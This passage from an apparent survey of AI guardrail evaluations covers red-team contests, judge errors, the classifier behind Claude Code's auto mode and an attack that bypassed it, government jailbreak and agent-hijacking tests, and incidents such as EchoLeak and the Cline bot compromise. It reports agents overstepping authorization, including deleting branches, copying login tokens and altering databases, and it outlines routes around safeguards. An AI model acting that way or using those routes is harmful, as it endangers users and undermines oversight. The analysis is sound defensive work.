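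The tracker also reports that in one of Gray Swan's competitions, which ran from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model. Because most participants failed, these rates may be a poor guide to what the best of them could do to a particular model.

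The 2.8% is close to the overall success rate of 3.2% in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. But an attempt in November was one message from a user, while an attempt in the earlier contest was one trial of an injection in a prepared scenario. If only the entries that participants submitted for judging were counted, the earlier contest's rate would be 12.8%.

Gray Swan does not make the leading models it ranks, so it is more independent than a developer testing its own, though AI developers have sponsored its competitions. The tracker's December 2 changelog also mentions an injection result for a version of Nemotron labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet". This appears to be Gray Swan's own product, so that model's ranking warrants more caution than the others.

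### Judges that mislabel success

Testers need a way to decide whether each attack worked. For a harmful action this can be simple, because software can check whether the agent sent the money or deleted the file. For a harmful answer, researchers often use another language model to judge it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack can also fool the judge along with the model, so that the tester records a successful attack as a failure.

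Tests can overstate how well layered guardrails work when an output filter resembles the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. Both may miss the same harmful answers, so the filter gets a nearly perfect score despite letting them through. In the extreme case, a developer could use the judge itself as the filter and block everything it flags. The measured attack success rate would then be zero, no matter how many harmful answers got through.

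Judge errors matter more as models get better at resisting attacks. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of failed attacks as successes but never misses a real one. If 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed against a weak model, the recorded count will be about 109, close to the true number. If only 5 succeed against a strong model, the recorded count will be about 15, three times the true number. At success rates below 1%, measured differences between models may therefore come from judge errors unless people check the recorded successes by hand.

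The definition of success can also change a score without anyone making an error. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, an attack usually had to stay hidden from the user to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reply met those criteria in only 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action. Its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts, four times the published rate. A warning in the reply is useful if the user can still undo the damage, but not if the agent has already sent private files to a stranger.

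Even two groups within one study may face different standards. Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with automated attacks. An automated attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task, but human attackers also had to let the agent finish the user's task. People still succeeded more often, so the comparison probably understates their advantage. In other studies, a stricter rule for one side could reverse the result.

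### Aging test sets

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative once developers have trained against it. The organizers of the injection contest gave each participating developer all the attack data on its own models to help make them more robust. Sharing the data makes sense for users' safety, but outsiders can't easily tell how much it contributes to any later improvement on the old attacks.

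Keeping the attacks secret reduces this problem but makes the results harder to check. Gray Swan keeps its tracker's test items private so they stay out of training data. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. They offer tests on the full set on request. Other researchers can therefore repeat the method but cannot check all the attacks for duplicates or badly scored cases.

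Rando and colleagues point out that companies update closed models without announcing it, sometimes to block attacks that researchers have just published. If a second tester then measures a lower attack success rate, the first tester may have made a mistake or the company may have fixed the weakness. Results can't be usefully compared unless each one includes at least a date and a model version.

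Gray Swan keeps collecting attacks so that its tests don't become outdated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds of the injection contest in late 2025, in the first quarter of 2026, and in April, June, July and August. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the October relaunch focused on agents and offered $300,000 in prizes. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents, including the harnesses that customers use. This comes closer to testing the whole stack than giving a model a prepared conversation does.

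Adding new attacks keeps a test relevant but makes its results harder to compare over time. If attacks succeed less often in August than in April, the models may have improved or the August scenarios may have been harder for attackers. Testers can find out which by running old and new models on the same new set. Dziemian and colleagues did something similar when they added Gemini 3 Pro to their rerun of the 2,679 attacks. Of these attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, although none had been collected from the newer model.

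FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A cost is easier to use in a threat model than a percentage because it can be compared with an attacker's budget. But it is the cost of the best attack the testers knew, and it can drop suddenly when someone finds a cheaper one.

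## A deployed product: the safety figures for Claude Code's auto mode and the attack that followed

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a programmer's own computer. It originally asked for approval before most of these actions. In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, in which classifiers make most of the approval decisions, and in August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic published test results both times. Outsiders tested it over the same months and got much worse results on some attacks.

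### What auto mode checks

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented auto mode as a safer alternative to a setting that skips all permission checks. Some developers used that setting because they couldn't leave a long task running if Claude kept stopping to ask for approval.

In incidents at Anthropic, Claude had deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. No attacker was involved. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, a prompt injection has hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier for the first two because it had real examples of both, but the later dispute was about attackers.

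Auto mode has two layers. The first is a probe that scans what the agent reads, including files, web pages and command output. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning but still lets the agent read it. The second, the transcript classifier, judges actions before they run. An injection therefore has to influence the agent despite the probe and then lead to an action the classifier accepts. Anthropic wrote in March that this is "significantly harder" than getting past either layer alone. The claim is plausible, but none of the three tests Anthropic published at the time measured resistance to injection.

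The transcript classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and hostile text from a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. When Anthropic also included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Given only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

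The drawback, as with Chrome's User Alignment Critic, is that the classifier often can't identify the source of a detail, such as the name of a job the agent is about to cancel.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows read-only tools, and it also allows edits to files inside the project because the user can review them through version control. The classifier checks the rest, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Its instructions include more than 20 rules on what to block, and by default it treats only the user's current code repository as trusted. Auto mode also suspends any user rule that approves a very broad class of commands, such as all Python programs, because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip the classifier.

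When one agent delegates work to another, its instruction looks like a user request to the classifier monitoring the second agent, so almost anything would seem authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions again before the first agent receives the results.

### The first error rates

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model makes a quick yes-or-no judgment on whether to block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the model looks at the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

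Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, whereas in ordinary layered guardrails any one layer can stop an attack. Adding the second stage therefore lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate. Anthropic published figures for each stage in March.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
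|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On the employees' traffic, the second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to about 40, but it also made the miss rate on real overeager actions more than two and a half times as high. False alarms are also less of a problem in auto mode than in many products, because the agent receives the reason for a block and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

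Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most informative of the three because it comes from actions Claude actually attempted. But it represents only about nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterward, so it omits any that nobody noticed.

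In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness in April with 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Each request made the user's goal clear but left open exactly what the agent should change, how far it should go or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized.

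Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. On cleanup tasks, where this happened most, the miss rate was 92.9%. Version control can restore an edited file, but it can't undo what other software has done after reading the edited version.

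On the 160 actions it did check, the classifier was no better than chance at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous actions and 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues say that their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads were very different. They are right, and a particular user cannot tell from either figure what to expect. The situations in Ji and colleagues' test will be rare for someone who gives precise instructions and more common for someone who often types "clean this up". Anthropic's August article gave no new miss rate for the 52 overeager actions, so it is unclear how much the classifier has improved on them.

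### Auto mode against human approval

Anthropic reported that by August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. For many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode was therefore approving prompts quickly or running with no checks.

To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

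Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow from that.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

By these numbers, a tired reviewer would add little to auto mode. Auto mode alone missed 116 commands (11.0%), and 110 (10.4%) would still have got through if the testers could have stopped commands too. Auto mode missed 12% of the commands that testers approved but only 4% of those they refused, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

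The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have approved commands more carelessly than usual. Knowing that they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful. Anthropic didn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, which a full comparison would need. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these problems to explain easily. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

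Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

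This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The flagging could also distort the result if Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily, for instance because the classifier had blocked something in them. The flagged auto mode sessions would then include more harmless ones, and their rate of harm would look lower.

Anthropic also described individual successes. In one, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training runs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Such cases show that the classifier can prevent expensive accidents, but not how often it fails to. A customer's report that about 10% of its sessions included a block doesn't show this either, because at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session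 with 26 checked actions would have about a 10% chance of a block from false alarms alone.

The evidence strongly supports the claim that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than a typical user clicking through prompts. It doesn't show that auto mode is better than a careful reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Auto mode against its earlier version and a rival

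The best evidence that auto mode improved comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that worked with Anthropic on a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that the classifier had missed. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public or private. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had no access to.

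The new version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence of a real improvement, since Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to attacks it hadn't seen. The headline fall in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, is slightly less convincing because it also includes attacks that Anthropic had seen. If the old version had missed 12% of the held-out attacks too, the new one would have missed about 8% of them.

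Anthropic published no false alarm rate for the new version on ordinary traffic, so some of the gain could have come from blocking more actions in general. Apollo also used attacks prepared in advance and didn't develop new ones against the improved classifier. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate in normal use.

Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to run a comparison with OpenAI's Codex. The company wrote 72 scenarios, which it kept secret from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. In each scenario, an outsider tried to hijack the agent through something the agent read. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as the theft of private data.

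| Model and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% each |
| Latest Claude models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

Much of this comparison was fair. Both products faced the same scenarios the same number of times and used the same browser tools, built by Trajectory Labs. The testers had optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, which would normally make a rival look better, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still did much worse. But Anthropic had had time to fix Opus 4.7's weaknesses in its newer models, possibly including the ones these attacks exploited.

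The result therefore supports only the claim that Claude Code resisted this set of attacks better than Codex did in July 2026. It may not hold for later versions. OpenAI had updated Auto-review the week before Anthropic published, and Anthropic acknowledged that the update could change the results. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension.

### Zero successes, and what auto mode contributed

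Trajectory Labs' test became the main evidence that auto mode protects users against attackers. Anthropic presented it as a demonstration of defense in depth, but it shows very little about what auto mode added, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even with permission checks off. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models at 720 attempts each, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode could have stopped at most two attacks that the models hadn't already resisted.

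The test is more informative about OpenAI's guardrail, auto-review, which reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by 69%, from 137 to 42. Measuring auto mode in the same way would have required attacks that often got past the newer Claude models. Anthropic advises treating the figures as a measurement of the underlying model, not of every safeguard in a real deployment.

Even for the product as a whole, zero successful attacks in 720 attempts is limited evidence of safety. The attempts repeated only 72 scenarios, and no attacker had studied Opus 5 with auto mode on and adjusted the attacks until they worked.

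Some Anthropic staff described the protection much more confidently. In July, Cat Wu told Willison in a public conversation that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". When the test results came out in August, Thariq Shihipar joked that the article should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", a reference to Willison's warning. Willison wrote that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package if doing so looked like a normal part of the job. When auto mode launched, he had preferred a sandbox with fixed rules to a defense that relies on AI.

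### Rehberger's attack

On August 26, less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on it in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026). The user had asked Claude Code only to summarize a web page, but a series of steps that each looked reasonable led it to run an attacker's code. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs, and two configurations of a variant worked in three of five and four of five.

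Rehberger put the success rate at 60% to 80% but stressed that the sample was small. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 95%, so they don't reliably show how often the attack would work. They do show that the zero result in Trajectory Labs' test did not hold for an attack designed for the current product, which is what Rehberger set out to check.

Other outsiders had already got past auto mode. In July, AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reported that hostile material in a software library could lead Codex, and Claude Code with earlier models, to run an attacker's code, but it gave no success rate. On August 12, an independent tester, veganmosfet, got Claude Code to run untrusted code in six of ten trials (*Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, 2026), but still called Opus 5 with auto mode the hardest target they had seen.

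The outsiders' results don't show that auto mode is easy to bypass, because skilled people chose their best attacks and the reports don't include how many ideas failed first.

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, called Rehberger one of the most credible researchers in the field. Willison later agreed with a reader that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website. He called it a "confused environment attack", in which an agent's environment leads it to do something harmful. A probe that looks for planted instructions may have nothing to detect in such a case. A collection of prompt injection scenarios, however large, could also miss this kind of attack.

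Willison also noted that in a few of the successful attacks, Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. The classifier may have blocked it partly because it doesn't receive the results of commands. It may therefore have lacked the evidence that led Claude to act, and stopping a running program can look destructive. These false alarms left the attacker's program running, as well as wasting time.

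### Anthropic's reply

*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Rehberger told Anthropic about the attack and that Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed. According to Crosley's fuller account, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", meaning that it didn't treat the finding as a vulnerability to fix. It described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and no security guarantee. It said the classifier couldn't be expected to catch determined attacks made up of individually harmless steps, and that the real security boundary was isolation by the operating system together with limits on network access.

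Rehberger thought this reply didn't fit with the publicity about a 0.00% attack success rate. Crosley thinks that the reply and the figure can both be true, but that Anthropic should never have marketed the figure as a property of the product.

The reply matches what Anthropic's engineers had written elsewhere. In May, Anthropic said that any probabilistic defense has a miss rate above zero and that it had put most of its engineering effort into containment. The August article also acknowledged that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. But a reader who saw the figure of zero, or heard that Anthropic had mitigated nearly every attack, could reasonably have taken either as a promise about attackers in general. Rehberger notes that Boris Cherny, also of Anthropic, had written that the layers could reduce the success rate of unseen attacks to about zero.

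The evidence therefore doesn't show that auto mode is safe against a skilled attacker who targets it, and Anthropic's reply doesn't claim that it is. The evidence does show that current Claude models with auto mode resisted 72 unfamiliar attacks developed against an older model, which is useful to a user worried about mass-produced attacks that no one has updated. A company that expects someone to target its programmers needs the isolation that Anthropic, Rehberger and Willison all recommend.

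### Changes since August

Anthropic tightened auto mode within a week of Rehberger's post, though Crosley found nothing in the release notes to show whether the changes would have stopped the attack. A version released on September 1 no longer automatically approves certain attempts to get around network limits or obtain cloud credentials, unless the user's settings mark them as expected. It also asks before Claude first reads a file outside the project, and users can choose to block such reads. The next day, Anthropic added an option for running Claude Code unattended that refuses any action that would otherwise wait for a person's approval.

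The same September 1 release also corrected a sandbox error in which adding a dot to the end of a blocked web address bypassed the block. Once someone finds a mistake like this in a fixed rule, engineers can correct it completely, which they can't do for a classifier's mistaken judgment about consent.

In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is also the starting mode for new unattended "routines" on Anthropic's cloud wherever it is available, and users can't choose a different mode for them. Some actions still wait for a person, but the classifier decides most of what would otherwise need approval. The study of 1,053 testers is less relevant to these runs because there may be no user present to compare auto mode with.

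## Government tests and recorded incidents

Rehberger attacked Claude Code as any customer could, without Anthropic's help. Government testers often have much better access. CyberScoop reports that between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and its monitoring models. The institute used them to test whether GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would help with biological weapons. Testers with that access can study one layer at a time, so they may find weaknesses that outsiders would miss. It is therefore hard to estimate from their results how long an ordinary criminal would take.

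### How long a jailbreak takes

In 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, found that all the models it tested were "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Some gave harmful answers even without an attack.

By December 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 leading systems. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reports that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but that the best-protected models had become much harder to break. The expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI describes an increase in the time needed from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months (Davies, 2025). The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, according to UKTN (2025).

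This is strong evidence that better safeguards slow attackers, but it applies to a narrow set of requests. Davies reports that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies appear to have put their best filters where a failure could kill the most people. A bank can't assume that a fraudster would need hours to jailbreak the same model.

Davies also found that models' general capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and attributes the gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, which is unsurprising because a developer can't force people who download a model to run its filters.

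Expert hours measure only the time needed to find the first successful jailbreak, which others may then reuse until the company blocks it. Seven hours is less than a day's work for a specialist, though a beginner might need weeks or never succeed.

In 2026 measures of effort other than expert hours became more useful. The automated attack that UK AISI published in February, described earlier, generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker using it mainly needs queries and accounts, and a count of expert hours includes neither. In July FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates costs in dollars, reported no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That result doesn't show what an attacker with $50,000 could do.

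*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, reports UK AISI's most recent test of leading models. Both models broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted route in. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and they state that the results do not reflect public deployment. The test shows how much damage could follow if the guardrails failed, but not how often they would fail.

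Buyers can use only part of what UK AISI learns. Its trends report is not meant to compare developers, and the institute withholds details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse. Readers learn that every system had weaknesses, but not which product had the worst. After Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations that the institute had published. The institute has since published more, including the December cyber test. It describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, so its access depends on the companies' continued agreement.

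### US tests of agent hijacking

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, has directly tested agent hijacking by indirect prompt injection. Jailbreak tests do not cover this kind of attack.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading models. The testers used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks while reading content that may contain planted instructions. The best of the benchmark's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

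The US team then worked with UK AISI to write new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks and measured success on others, so the result wouldn't depend on tricks that suited one task. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

As with the FAR.AI stack, both figures are accurate for the same, unchanged system. A customer who took 11% as the risk from a capable attacker would have underestimated it by a factor of seven.

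When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. As in Gray Swan's benchmarks, the rate stayed well below 100% because some cases were much harder than others. The testers also added more dangerous goals, such as stealing a database or getting the agent to run an attacker's program, and success varied widely between goals. An average that counts a harmless prank the same as a stolen database can hide the success rate for the attacks that matter most to a customer.

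Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and the figures for current models are far lower. Comparing the old and new attacks is still useful because both were tested on the same agent. But that agent was a model in a simulated environment, without the filters, confirmations and containment that a vendor might add to a product.

CAISI came closer to testing a full product later in 2025, when it examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates its own browser and computer. OpenAI published an account of the results that September. CAISI's experts found two previously unknown weaknesses in the conventional software. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections would stop an attacker from using them, but CAISI combined the weaknesses with a hijacking attack on the model and got past those protections about half the time.

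A real attacker who did the same could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

This case is one of the clearest examples of layers failing together. The software flaws alone were apparently harmless, and an attacker who hijacked the model would have had less to exploit if the software had been sound. A team that tested only the model or only the software could have passed the part it tested. Outsiders know about the case because OpenAI chose to publish it. No public list exists of the products that CAISI has tested without finding such a flaw.

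CAISI reported in September 2025 that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The tests were simulated, and CAISI ran them under a White House plan that called for evaluations of Chinese models. The ratio doesn't show the absolute risk, which could be 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

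The US government has since expanded a program that gives its scientists access to unreleased models to include Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, according to Rozen and Godoy in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. Testing before release gives companies time to fix what the government finds, but it also means that the version tested may differ from the one customers use.

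### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, instead bought or opened ordinary accounts without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it how people could misuse commercial AI, and the GAO released its findings on November 18, 2026.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four tests, one each of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the most-used AI platforms in April 2026. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to a scenario about attacking the electrical grid. GAO labels the platforms A to D and does not reveal which is which.

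All four were chatbots and the tester was the user, so these were tests of jailbreaks, not of a stranger hijacking an agent. They tested model training, filters and account monitoring, but provide no evidence about permission rules or containment.

Every platform at some point denied a request, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got around the safeguards each time with what the GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". They needed under 12 hours per platform to get information that the GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. They checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Brinsa (2026) adds in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the experts included a bomb squad commander, and that the investigators neither built a device nor verified every step.

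The investigators first tried prewritten prompts from NIST, the nonprofit research organization MITRE and academic studies, but according to Brinsa, those prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators succeeded only when they improvised in response to each chatbot's answers. If they had stopped after the prewritten prompts, they could have reported that the guardrails held on all four platforms.

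| What was counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Platforms that gave way to the prewritten prompts | 0 of 4 |
| Platforms that gave way once investigators improvised | 4 of 4 |
| ChatGPT answers that OpenAI judged to fall short of its current policy | 3 of 325 |

The last row comes from OpenAI's letter to the GAO, as Brinsa reports it. ChatGPT's guardrails fell short in less than 1% of answers, but they still failed in the only test. This may be because a few bad answers are all an attacker needs, because the investigators assembled a plan partly from answers that looked acceptable individually, or both.

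People then disagreed about whether the safeguards had "failed". Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said in a video interview that "those safeguards didn't work". One company had told the GAO that of more than 300 prompts, about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected toward something safer. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Walsh granted this was "almost showing off their safeguards" but pointed out that the investigators still got what they wanted.

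The GAO is more careful in its written findings, where it states that its prompts triggered the safeguards and that it then circumvented them. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of 11 outlets, found that news coverage differed over which of these two points to emphasize. For example, Dille (2026) wrote in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that guardrails "failed to prevent" investigators from developing the plans.

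Anthropic told the GAO that it assumes an attacker can defeat any single safeguard, so it adds layers to improve the chances of preventing misuse. By that standard, the system still works if an attacker gets past a refusal but another layer stops the attack. In these tests, no other layer stopped it in time. One company suspended the covert account, but only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day, and the GAO couldn't tell whether guardrails or errors were responsible.

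It is therefore fair to say that each stack failed its one test, because it existed to keep such information from the user. Some layers did work, though. They detected the danger and refused, which delayed the investigators and might have made a less persistent person give up.

It is much less certain how common such failures are. The GAO tested each platform once and, according to The Stochastic Parrot, noted that its sample was not statistically significant. Even if these four tests were a random sample of similar attempts, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%. The results also can't be used to rank the companies, because the GAO hid their names and the two scenarios may differ in difficulty.

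The tests also don't show how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could find alone, because none of the four included a comparison group with only a search engine. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new but says the platforms turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The plans had mistakes, too. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one had roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets.

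All four companies said they had improved their products since the spring, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Google noted that the GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the GAO's findings. The companies may well be right, since scores on several public tests rose over the same months. To check, someone would have to repeat the covert tests on the current versions and again let investigators improvise.

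### Flaws and attacks in commercial agents

Incidents can reveal what a laboratory test leaves out, including settings that somebody got wrong and fixes that didn't work.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers workers' questions using their email, files and chats. An attacker only had to send a worker an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an ordinary question, it could pass private information to the attacker without the worker clicking on anything.

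Microsoft had several guardrails against this. A classifier checked what Copilot read for planted instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule limited which addresses an answer could contact. Aim's researchers got past all of them. The classifier did not flag the email as an attack, and the filter didn't cover every kind of link. The browser rule worked as written, but it allowed some Microsoft services that could relay data to an outsider.

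The overly broad list of trusted services was a mistake in a fixed rule, like the sandbox error in Claude Code, so engineers could correct it completely. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, scoring it 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It fixed Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said the flaw had affected none of them. Aim had reported the flaw in January, about five months before the public disclosure.

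Salesforce's Agentforce, which companies use to build agents for sales and customer service, had a similar weakness. In September 2025 another security company, Noma Security, reported that a hijacked Agentforce agent could send customer records to an outside website. The product restricted which sites it would contact, but its list of trusted sites included an address whose registration had lapsed, and Noma bought that address for about $5. Salesforce regained control of the address and began enforcing a stricter list. As with EchoLeak, researchers demonstrated the flaw, and there was no known victim.

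An incident in February 2026 reached users. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used an AI bot running on Claude to sort the problem reports filed on its public code repository. Anyone could file a report, so text from strangers reached a model that could run commands. On February 9, the security researcher Adnan Khan publicly warned that an attacker could hijack the bot and then release a fake version of Cline's software. He said the company had not answered earlier private reports.

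Cline had separated the bot from the credentials for publishing new versions, which is the kind of containment that security agencies recommend. But the bot's process shared stored files with the process that held those credentials, which gave an attacker a way to reach them. The other barrier was the model's training, which Khan showed was unreliable.

Cline shut the bot down soon after Khan's warning and began replacing its credentials, but mistakenly left one exposed credential active. On February 17 an unknown person used it to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. People downloaded this version roughly 4,000 times in the approximately eight hours it was available. It installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on their computers without asking. OpenClaw is not itself malicious, which limited the harm. Cline withdrew the release, revoked the credential and changed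 how it authorizes new versions.

In both EchoLeak and the Cline case, a limit outside the model had a gap that its designers hadn't noticed. A vendor's statement that a product uses containment is therefore incomplete evidence of safety. Buyers also need to know what the agent can still reach, and whether anyone has tried to get from there to something valuable.

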